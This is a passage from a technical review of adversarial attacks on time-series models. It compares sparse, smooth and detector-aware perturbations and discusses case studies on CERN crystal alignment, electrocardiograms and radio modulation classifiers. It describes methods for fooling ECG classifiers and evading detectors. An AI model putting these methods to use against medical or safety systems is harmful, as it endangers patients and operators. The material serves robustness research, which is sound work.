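| Traffic, PGD then pruning | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.277 | 0.362 | 0.464 |

Changing five other series doubled the loss on the electricity data, but changing one or three on the traffic data made the forecasts slightly better. Pruning can weaken an attack this way because PGD chose all the changes together, and those that remain may have little effect without the others. The series with the largest total change also may not be the ones that affect the forecast most. Carlini and Wagner's pruning rule accounts for this by multiplying each change by the gradient.

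The probabilistic attack was stronger on the electricity data, but it keeps the number of changed series within κ only on average, so a single draw can exceed that limit. The pruned attack never changes more than κ series. Both attacks could change a value by at most half the largest past value. As the formula is written, this maximum is taken across all ten series, so if one series peaks at 1,000 and another at 10, the attacker may move the second by 500.

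Other attacks on forecasters limit the number of time steps they alter. The preprint *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) describes an attack on energy forecasts that alters 40 per cent of the input's time steps and does nearly as much damage as one that alters them all. It does this by making larger changes at each step it alters, so the two attacks are not compared at equal ℓ∞ size.

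*INTARG* (2026), another preprint, describes an attacker who chooses when to attack a model that makes predictions continuously. At each moment, the attacker calculates a prediction interval, the range in which the true value should fall, and compares its width with those of recent intervals. For a 10 per cent attack rate, the attacker acts only if the new interval would be among the widest tenth, which suggests that the prediction is uncertain. The attacker then uses FGSM or an iterative version of it. The attack rate limits how often the attacker acts, but each perturbation can still be dense.

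### Editing the points of a pen stroke

All the attacks described so far add numbers to the original values. In the preprint *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) instead insert and delete points in sequences of pen-tip positions over time. They call the attack AITE.

AITE chooses the points using Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an input support a prediction. Grad-CAM weights each feature channel in one of the network's later layers by the average gradient of the true class's score with respect to that channel, then adds the weighted channels together. This gives every time step a salience score. AITE deletes the most salient point that is not an endpoint and inserts a new point halfway between the pair of adjacent points with the lowest average salience. It repeats this until the network gives a wrong answer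 or the attack reaches its maximum number of edits.

Each edit affects a small part of the pen's path but changes values across a longer stretch of the array. Suppose one pen coordinate is (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Inserting 0.5 after the first point and deleting the 4 gives (0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5). The pen covers the same line, but four of the six values have changed, so this single edit would count as four changes under an ℓ0 budget. The ℓ2 distance is 1.80, while the DTW distance, which allows for shifts in timing, is 1.12.

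Tamura and colleagues generated the attacks on one convolutional network and then tested the same altered characters on three others. The table gives accuracy in per cent on digits and on Chinese characters.

| Data and attack | Attacked network | Second convolutional network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Digits, basic iterative | 10.9 | 72.9 | 93.9 | 91.3 |
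| Digits, Carlini–Wagner | 0.7 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Digits, AITE | 25.5 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Chinese, none | 95.0 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| Chinese, basic iterative | 53.5 | 75.3 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| Chinese, Carlini–Wagner | 0.7 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| Chinese, AITE | 29.2 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 47.9 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack was much stronger on the network it had access to, but AITE transferred far better to other networks. This is partly because a minimum-norm attack stops just past one network's decision boundary, which may not be far enough to cross another's. The networks may also share a weakness to changes in timing, whichever points the attacker edits. Randomly placed edits would have tested this explanation, but Tamura and colleagues did not include them.

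Tamura and colleagues compared salience with the size of the input gradient as ways to choose which points to attack. On digits, salience reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 25.5 per cent, while the gradient reduced it to 64.6 per cent. But the edits chosen by salience also distorted the characters more. When they drew the characters as images, the average ℓ2 distance from the original was 14.3 with salience and 9.9 with the gradient. Salience may therefore have done better partly because it caused a larger change.

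### Which comparisons held distortion equal

| Comparison | Equal | Not equal |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' intervals and a dense attack | Limit on each change | Number of changes, ℓ1 and ℓ2 size |
| SFAttack and six other attacks | Nominal ε of 0.25 | Reported ℓ2 size |
| ASLO and an ℓ1 penalty | Penalty coefficient | Success, ℓ2 size, number of changes |
| Two sparse attacks on a forecaster | Limit on each change | Number of series in a single draw |
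| 40 per cent and all of a forecaster's time steps | Forecast error, roughly | Size of each change |
| Handwriting edits and additive attacks | None | Every measure of size |

None of these experiments compares a sparse attack with a dense one at equal ℓ2 size. In principle, the sparse attack cannot do better in such a comparison, because the dense attack may use any perturbation the sparse one can. So if SFAttack does need a smaller ℓ2 size, the reason must be a better loss or a better search rather than the restriction to an interval itself.

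An experiment could still measure how much weaker an attack becomes when it can change only part of the series. To first order, this depends on the share of the gradient's energy (its squared ℓ2 norm) in that part. If an interval contains 80 per cent of the energy, the best attack within it lowers the margin √0.8 times, or about 89 per cent, as much as an unrestricted attack of the same ℓ2 size. With 25 per cent of the energy, it lowers the margin half as much as the unrestricted attack.

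## Tests of whether people and detectors notice the change

Attackers limit the size of a perturbation partly to keep it from being noticed, but size measures visibility only indirectly. A person looking at a curve may also notice different things than a program screening a server's inputs. Tests with human viewers are rare, and most tests of detection programs have used attacks that were not designed to evade them.

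### Sawtooth patterns and a smoother attack

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, object that the basic iterative method leaves visible marks on a series. It often pushes neighbouring points in opposite directions, to +ε and −ε, and the resulting sawtooth stands out against a smooth curve. Their smooth gradient method, SGM, minimises

−μ·D(f(x), f(x + δ)) + α‖δ‖₂ + λ Σ |δᵢ − δᵢ₊₁|.

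Here f(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. The second term keeps the perturbation small, and the third penalises every difference between neighbouring values of δ. All three weights were 1 in the main experiments. The gradient of D is zero when δ is zero, so the attack starts from a random perturbation.

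Pialla and colleagues attacked the network InceptionTime on all 128 UCR datasets. SGM changed predictions about as often as the basic iterative method did at ε = 0.1, with a smaller ℓ2 size on most datasets. But SGM without its smoothness penalty succeeded more often on almost every dataset, and increasing the penalty's weight λ reduced the number of successes on Beef and Car, the two datasets where they varied it. SGM also did slightly better than Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, they ran that attack with the same trade-off constant for every series instead of searching for a good one, which probably weakened it.

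Smoothness is measured by averaging (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)² over the series, which gives zero for a straight line and a large value for a zigzag. Across the archive, SGM's altered series ranked as the smoothest and the basic iterative method's as the least smooth, though ranks do not show how large the differences were.

Pialla and colleagues also plotted one Beef series that every attack had managed to change. They judged that the naked eye would miss only SGM's perturbation, although it had the largest ℓ2 size. Carlini and Wagner's perturbation was much smaller but still contained a sawtooth. This is the researchers' own judgement of a single example, but if other viewers agreed, ℓ2 size would be a poor guide to visibility.

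### The opposite claim about what people see

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* claims nearly the opposite, that people easily notice slow components such as level shifts and square waves, while rapid oscillation looks like noise. Gu and colleagues' attack, SFAttack, therefore filters out the lowest frequencies. The table applies both rules to three perturbations of an eight-point series, each with a peak of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.28.

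| Perturbation | SGM's smoothness penalty | Energy removed by SFAttack's filter |
|---|---|---|
| All eight points up by 0.1 | 0 | 100% |
| First four up, last four down | 0.2 | 82% |
| Alternately up and down | 1.4 | 3% |

SGM's penalty is zero for the flat shift, which SFAttack's filter removes completely. The sawtooth has the highest penalty under SGM and passes through the filter almost intact.

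Neither group tested its claim with human viewers. Pialla and colleagues compared plots themselves, while Gu and colleagues appeal to intuition, show plotted examples and measure imperceptibility by ℓ2 size. All three perturbations in the table have the same ℓ2 size, so it cannot settle the dispute.

Both claims could also be true, but of different series. A sawtooth of 0.1 may be hidden by the noise in a sensor recording but visible in the smooth spectrum of a beef sample. Viewers may notice a level shift only if they have seen the original curve. A proper test would match the perturbations for ℓ2 size and success rate, then measure how often viewers pick out the altered series, with and without the original beside it.

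### Whether the altered series keeps its class

A perturbation that nobody notices could still change what a series represents. Pialla and colleagues checked for this using digits written in the air, which are easy to read when plotted. SGM changed 82.9 per cent of the network's predictions, but the altered digits looked the same to the researchers as the originals.

Most series are harder to read, so on about 20 UCR datasets Pialla and colleagues used the predictions of a nearest-neighbour classifier with the DTW distance as a stand-in for the true class. On most of these datasets, the classifier gave most series the same class before and after the attack. On three, it put every altered series into a single class, and Pialla and colleagues conclude that the underlying classes had changed. But the perturbation may instead have fooled this classifier too, since Karim and colleagues had already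 shown that attacks can fool classifiers of this kind.

### Learned image distances

For images, researchers have developed distances that agree better with human judgement than ℓp sizes do. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained neural network, compares the features at each position in several layers, and takes a weighted average of the squared differences. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like the original.

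DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also compares network features. It measures similarity in texture from each feature's average over the whole image, and similarity in structure from the correlation between the two images' features. Two photographs of the same lawn can therefore have a small distance even if the blades of grass are in different places.

A lower value means that the two images are more similar by the chosen measure. Neither distance has a general threshold below which people see no difference, so a low value does not prove that the change is invisible. An average can also be low when a small area has changed conspicuously. Suppose a sparse attack produces a squared feature difference of 0.9 at 1 per cent of positions and zero elsewhere, while a dense attack produces 0.02 everywhere. The averages are 0.009 and 0.02, so the sparse attack has the lower distance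 even if its changed pixels are plainly visible.

Both distances are computed with neural networks, so an attacker can follow their gradients. An attack that minimises LPIPS may find a change that barely alters the network's features but that a person can see. Neither distance applies directly to a time series. Someone could compare plots of the two series, but the result would depend on line thickness and axis scale.

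### Detectors for altered series

Pialla and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network to tell altered series from originals, with equal numbers of each, so random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Attack | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 62.0% |
| SGM without the smoothness penalty, clipped | 57.0% |
| SGM without the smoothness penalty | 56.5% |
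| Carlini–Wagner | 55.7% |
| SGM | 54.5% |

They take this as proof that smooth perturbations are better at fooling detectors, but SGM's perturbations were also smaller than those of the basic iterative method on most datasets, which weakens the evidence. Removing the smoothness penalty alone raised the detector's accuracy by only 2 points. They add that a deeper network might have done better, so the low figures may partly reflect a weak detector.

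Their other defence was adversarial training, in which they doubled each training set by adding SGM examples. SGM's success rate then fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, reaching zero on 72. Those 72 networks may still be vulnerable. If training made their gradients smaller, SGM's size penalty may have stopped the search too early, as ASLO's penalty seems to have done on MACNN. Raising μ, or using an attack with a fixed budget, would test this.

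Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, built a detector that needs no adversarial examples for training. It turns each series into a recurrence plot, a square image in which the pixel at row t and column u shows the absolute difference between the values at times t and u. Small perturbations appear as local specks. The detector then works as follows:

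- Make two more versions of the plot with standard image operations, one that suppresses small specks and one that amplifies them.
- Describe the local contrast in each of the three plots with two numbers, which gives six features.
- Compare these features with those of clean series and flag the outliers.

They tested the detector on the 85 datasets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had attacked with FGSM and the basic iterative method. They later added PGD and a momentum version of the iterative method. All four attacks were dense, with ε = 0.1. The detector ranked significantly above an earlier one, which had failed to produce usable features on 13 datasets.

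The published comparison gives only ranks, so it does not show what share of attacks the detector caught. The ranks are based on accuracy, which depends on what proportion of the inputs are adversarial. In one test, two thirds of the series were adversarial, so a program that flagged every series would have been 67 per cent accurate.

### Are sparse changes easier to detect?

The preprint *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* directly compares sparse and dense attacks, but in forecasting rather than classification. It describes a detector that splits an input series into several shorter ones, for example by taking every fourth reading. The detector runs the model on each and flags the input if the forecasts disagree. It assumes that a perturbation designed for the whole series will not affect all the shorter ones in the same way.

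The preprint's sparse attack, which changes 40 per cent of the time steps, was compared with a dense attack of similar effect. The sparse attack raised the mean absolute error of the forecasts from 0.257 to 0.403, and the dense one raised it to 0.425. The detector missed 1.0 per cent of the sparse attacks and 1.9 per cent of the dense ones, with false alarms on 5.8 per cent of clean series in both cases.

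The preprint's explanation is that leaving out some of the sparse attack's larger changes affects the forecast more. This is plausible, but the percentages imply a test set of about 103 series, so the difference is about one series. That is too little to show that sparse attacks are easier to detect.

Image detectors provide stronger evidence. *USAD*, a preprint by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), tests a batch of images at a time against a reference set of clean ones. Its detector combines two statistics. One compares how widely the classifier's internal features spread in each set. The other compares how those features respond when 200 faint patterns of random noise are added to each image.

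The detector shuffles the two sets together 100 times and recalculates the difference between them each time. It flags the batch if the original difference exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, so about 5 per cent of clean batches cause false alarms. Detection power is the share of adversarial batches that it flags.

Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 50 altered CIFAR-10 images, using Sparse-PGD with 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels and ℓ1-APGD with budgets of 10, 20 or 30. The spread statistic and the combined detector both had a power of 100 per cent in nearly every setting. At the smallest ℓ1 budget, the spread statistic flagged 97.7 per cent of batches. The noise statistic alone was much weaker against ℓ1-APGD, with a power of 23, 48 and 72 per cent at budgets of 10, 20 and 30.

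A dense attack that changes each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1/255 has an ℓ1 size of up to 12, close to the smallest ℓ1-APGD budget, so the two can be roughly compared. In two experiments, the spread statistic flagged 65 and 77 per cent of PGD batches at 1/255, compared with 97.7 per cent for ℓ1-APGD. Concentrated changes therefore seem easier to detect here, although the attacks use different algorithms and may have fooled the classifier on different images. At 3/255, the combined detector flagged every PGD batch as well.

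A detector with high power on batches of 50 altered images may still miss a single altered image. When Zhou and colleagues mixed dense PGD images at 8/255 into clean batches of 50, the combined detector flagged 65 per cent of batches with five altered images but only 5 per cent of batches with one, which is the expected false-alarm rate. They also warn that a harmless change in the kind of images arriving can trigger the detector.

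### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to fool it and the classifier together. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's statistic. The table gives detection power for batches of ten images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Detector | Ordinary PGD | PGD aimed at the detector too |
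|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% |
| Combined | 100% | 81.8% |

The spread statistic, which had been very effective against sparse attacks, lost most of its power. The combined detector performed better, flagging 99.8 per cent with batches of 20. The iterative attacks in these experiments ran for only five steps, so longer ones might evade it more often. The sparse attacks in the earlier test did not take the detector into account, so its near-perfect results may not hold for sparse attacks designed to evade it.

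*Keep the Lights On* calls its 40 per cent attack adaptive because the detector is built on the assumption that a perturbation covers the whole input. A stronger attacker would also try to make the forecasts from the shorter series agree with one another. According to the preprint, such an attacker could not predict which readings the defender will select, but the attacker could optimise the perturbation over many possible selections at once, much as others have averaged gradients to defeat randomised image defences.

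Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar assumed that the attacker did not know about their detector, and left tests against informed attackers to future work. Their recurrence plots miss some changes because they contain only differences between values. Adding 0.1 to every point leaves the plots unchanged, and a slow drift barely alters the differences between nearby times. SGM already tends to produce perturbations like these, so it would be a useful attack to try against the detector.

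## Case studies on recorded physical signals

A budget of 0.1 standard deviations is easy to apply to any series, but it has no physical meaning. The measuring instrument's own noise is a better guide, because a perturbation no larger than that noise could be mistaken for it. A case study can show whether such a budget is plausible for one instrument, but it usually covers only one or two networks, so it cannot show how often classifiers in the same field would fail. That failure rate is largely unknown in cardiology. The review *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* reports that few cardiovascular studies test their models against attacks.

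### Aligning crystals at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber before they damage the machine. A crystal does this only within a narrow range of angles. To find that range, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors, one near the crystal and one at the absorber, record beam losses. At the right angle, losses usually fall at the crystal and rise sharply at the absorber. A convolutional network labels each stretch of the recording as channelling (the crystal is steering properly), partial well (a weaker effect at the wrong angle) or no channelling.

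Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested how far noise could mislead this network. The electronics disturb each monitor independently, while fluctuations in the beam affect both together. The perturbation at time t in channel c therefore has two parts:

δ(t, c) = s(c) × [0.10·u(t) + 0.02·v(t, c)].

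Here s(c) is the channel's standard deviation in the original window, and the attacker chooses every u and v between −1 and 1. No reading can change by more than 0.12 standard deviations. If one channel rises by 0.12, the other must rise by at least 0.08, whereas an ordinary ℓ∞ budget of 0.12 would let the attacker raise one channel and lower the other by 0.12 each. The restriction matters because opposite movements in the two channels are the usual sign of channelling.

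Fink and colleagues chose 0.10 and 0.02 after examining ordinary beam-loss data and call them a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations, but they do not publish the noise measurements. Multiplying by s(c) is also questionable. A window with a tall peak has a larger standard deviation, which gives the attacker a larger budget, but electronic noise need not grow with the peak.

The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, on 296 test windows. Fine-tuning means further training on adversarial examples.

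| Shared and independent budgets | Original network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4 | 86.2 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2 | 57.8 |

The conclusion about the original network depends heavily on the noise estimate. If the true noise were twice the estimate, the relevant figure would be 39 per cent instead of 79. Fink and colleagues' formula also counts a window as robust if its label was wrong but stayed the same. If they applied it literally, the figures under attack could be about 6 points too high.

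The deployed software z-normalises each window and pads it with zeros to 630 time steps. Fink and colleagues included these operations in the gradient calculation, so their attack changes the raw readings. When they attacked the network's normalised input directly, robust accuracy appeared to be 9.5 per cent. But many of the altered inputs could not have come from any recording, because they no longer had the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that normalisation always gives. After they converted the altered inputs back to raw signals and rejected the invalid ones, robust accuracy was 76.7 per cent.

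That is slightly lower than the 79.4 per cent left by the attack designed for the whole pipeline. Either that attack missed some errors or the check was too lenient. The check covered the padding and the limit on each channel, but apparently not the shared component, so it may have accepted perturbations that moved the channels too far apart.

### One perturbation for many overlapping windows

During a scan, the network labels a new window after every reading. Each window drops the oldest reading and adds the newest. Operators look at the whole curve of class probabilities, so a single wrong label would probably not mislead them. An attacker needs one altered recording that makes the network mislabel several windows in a row.

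This is harder than attacking each window separately, because neighbouring windows share almost all their readings. Suppose each window has 100 readings in each of two channels, and the attacker wants to flip 16 windows in a row. Separate attacks could choose 3,200 changes, but the 16 windows together contain only 230 distinct values, and each change affects every window that includes it. If raising one reading lowers the margin by 0.3 in one window but raises it by 0.2 in the next, the attacker has to compromise. Each window is also normalized with its own mean and standard deviation, so the same change produces a slightly different input to the network in each window.

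Once an attacker has flipped the classification of one window, they can extend the run of flipped windows only by changing the two numbers in the newest reading. Fink and colleagues point out that ruling out every such change requires a proof of robustness, which is hard in general. But with only two numbers to choose, testing a fine grid of values would come close to showing whether any change works.

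Fink and colleagues instead optimised one perturbation over windows 190 to 205 together. It changed the predictions there from channelling to partial well and left the rest of the curve looking much the same. The network's design may have helped, since convolution and averaging respond similarly to a pattern wherever it lies in the window. They tested the perturbation on a single recording and judged the result by eye. Their attack used the complete recording, whereas someone altering the signal during a scan would have to choose each change before seeing the later readings.

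### Smoothed perturbations of heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that classifies recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms or noise. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

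Ordinary PGD left square-edged jumps in the traces that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues therefore added a blurred version of an array θ to the series:

x + (θ∗K₁ + θ∗K₂ + θ∗K₃ + θ∗K₄ + θ∗K₅)/5.

Each convolution ∗K replaces every value with a weighted average of its neighbours, over spans of 5 to 19 time steps. The attack first sets θ to an ordinary PGD perturbation, then updates it with 40 more gradient-sign steps, backpropagating through the averaging.

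A simpler average with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ shows the effect. If θ alternates between +10 and −10, the sawtooth averages to zero, but a long run of +10 stays at 10. The search therefore has to use slower changes, whereas the smoothness penalty in SGM only discourages fast ones.

The perturbation was made by averaging entries of θ, none of which could exceed 10 in size, so it had the same limit. The 2019 preprint gives no unit, but a later preprint by Jia and Liao cites the study for a limit of 10 microvolts. That is about 1 per cent of the tallest spike in a heartbeat, which is typically around 1 millivolt. Han and colleagues asked clinicians to judge the results rather than deriving the limit from the instrument's noise.

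The smoothed attack made the network misclassify 74 per cent of the test recordings that it had originally classified correctly. Two specialists then compared 250 altered traces with their originals and judged an average of 246.5 pairs to belong to the same class. They also tried to pick out the altered trace in each of 100 pairs, and were right 95 per cent of the time for ordinary PGD and 62 per cent for the smoothed attack.

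The smoothed traces were hard to spot, but the preprint is wrong to call them indistinguishable. The more accurate specialist got 65 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With 100 pairs, guessing would produce a score that high only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The comparison supports the view of Pialla and colleagues that people notice jagged changes, at least in heart traces. Averaging also shrinks many of the changes, so size may explain part of the difference.

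Another early study, *ECGadv* (2019), supports the same conclusion. Most people in its survey found perturbations optimised for smoothness less noticeable than those optimised for a small ℓ2 norm. Cardiologists gave the altered traces the same labels as the originals.

### Later attacks on electrocardiograms

The smoothed attack still works on a more recent network. Jia and Liao (2025), in the preprint *CPR*, ran it on a ResNet-18 trained on PTB-XL, a large public ECG collection, and the network's F1 score fell from 0.796 to 0.532. F1 combines the share of positive cases the network detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. A median filter raised the score under attack only to 0.541, while adversarial training on the same attack raised it to 0.712.

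In another preprint, *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025), the same researchers looked for a single perturbation that would work on any recording. They consider 10 microvolts too little for this because heart traces vary so much between people. They limit the perturbation to 100 microvolts in some leads and 200 in others, and to frequencies below 15 hertz. It fooled the network they had optimised it for on 82.5 per cent of recordings and a ResNet on 58.1 per cent. On two other datasets, the rates were 29 and 35 per cent.

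But this perturbation may change the correct diagnosis for the trace. It imitates the raised segment that doctors treat as a sign of a heart attack, and 90.2 per cent of the successful attacks produced that diagnosis. The cardiologists Jia and Liao consulted agreed that the altered traces looked like plausible disease. A doctor might therefore make the same diagnosis, in which case the classifier has labelled the falsified trace correctly.

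### Radio signals and the perturbation-to-noise ratio

A radio transmitter carries data by varying a wave's amplitude, frequency or phase, and modulation is the scheme it uses. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a convolutional network that recognises 11 kinds of modulation. Each input has 128 time steps with two coordinates each. They measured the attack by the perturbation-to-noise ratio, or PNR, which is the perturbation's power divided by the noise power. In decibels,

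PNR = PSR + SNR,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and PSR is the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which is the signal-to-distortion ratio with its sign reversed.

Suppose the signal has a power of 100, the noise 10 and the perturbation 1. The SNR is then 10 dB, the PSR is −20 dB and the PNR is −10 dB. The perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power, so its typical amplitude is about a third of the noise's.

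Sadeghi and Larsson treat a perturbation as practically unnoticeable if it has no more power than the noise, which is a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of at most 0 dB. The size of this limit relative to the signal depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

| SNR | PSR when PNR is 0 dB | Perturbation power as a share of signal power |
|---|---|---|
| 18 dB | −18 dB | 1.6% |
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 10% |
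| −10 dB | 10 dB | 1,000% |

A perturbation as powerful as the noise can drown out a very weak signal. Even when the signal is strong, such a perturbation doubles the total disturbance power, a 3 dB rise that a receiver monitoring its noise level might detect.

The white-box attack computes one gradient for each possible wrong class and scales it to an ℓ2 norm of 1. It then uses bisection to find the smallest step in each direction that is enough to change the label, and keeps the shortest of these steps. When the perturbation had about as much power as the noise (a PNR of about 0 dB), the network misclassified every input at all three plotted signal-to-noise ratios. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise's power or less still reduced accuracy considerably.

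This attack needs the exact input, the network's weights and perfect timing. To avoid needing the exact input, Sadeghi and Larsson computed one universal perturbation from the gradients of a sample of inputs, using the direction along which those gradients vary most. The sign of that direction is arbitrary, so if half the gradients pointed one way along it and half the other, the perturbation would help the attacker on only half the inputs. In their experiment, the perturbation still worked much better than random noise of equal power, and halved accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB.

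A universal perturbation computed on a different network was about as effective. Shifting the pattern circularly by any number of steps barely weakened it. An attacker could therefore transmit the same 128-step pattern repeatedly, and any window the receiver cut from the signal would contain a shifted copy. This avoids the compromise between overlapping windows that the collimator attack required.

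Some papers still use the PNR, such as the preprint *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), while others state an ℓ∞ budget. The preprint *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses a budget of 0.16 for adversarial training on signals with an SNR of 10 dB. If the average signal power is 1, the noise power is 0.1 and a sign step of 0.16 in both coordinates has a power of 0.051, so the PNR is about −3 dB, which is within Sadeghi and Larsson's limit.

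### Who could inject the perturbation?

The concern at CERN is noise rather than sabotage. The attack finds the worst disturbance within the noise limits, but real noise is very unlikely to take that exact shape, so the 79.4 per cent figure is not an estimate of the network's accuracy in an ordinary scan.

*ECGadv* distinguishes between altering a stored ECG and disturbing the measurement as it is taken. Someone who can edit stored files could substitute another patient's trace, but a system could detect this by comparing the trace with the patient's earlier recordings. A small perturbation is harder to detect this way because it leaves the patient's characteristic waveform largely intact.

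Disturbing a live measurement is much harder than altering a recorded one. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) wired a signal generator into an ECG device and tried to make a classifier label a healthy participant's heartbeats as abnormal. They designed short pulses to survive the device's filters and work at any point in a heartbeat. In simulation, the pulses produced the intended label 65.4 per cent of the time for one kind of abnormal beat and 56.2 per cent for another. In the live test, 40 injections added only about five labels of the first kind and three of the second.

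A specialist looking at the trace would also have noticed the pulses. Ono and colleagues concluded that the most likely attacker would be a hospital staff member with access to the device and inside knowledge of the network. Han and colleagues likewise thought their attack would be difficult to carry out on a real device, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

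Radio is more exposed to attack because anyone nearby can transmit, but the perturbation weakens and picks up noise as it travels through the air. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) accounts for the radio channel but assumes that the perturbation arrives synchronized with the signal. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that enough noise added after the attack completely cancelled the effect of universal perturbations. PGD perturbations computed for each input remained effective, but an outside attacker would have to know the signal before it arrived to compute them.

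In the preprint *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), the sender perturbs its own transmission so that an eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the modulation. The sender already knows the signal, so timing and access are not problems, but the intended receiver must still be able to decode the message.
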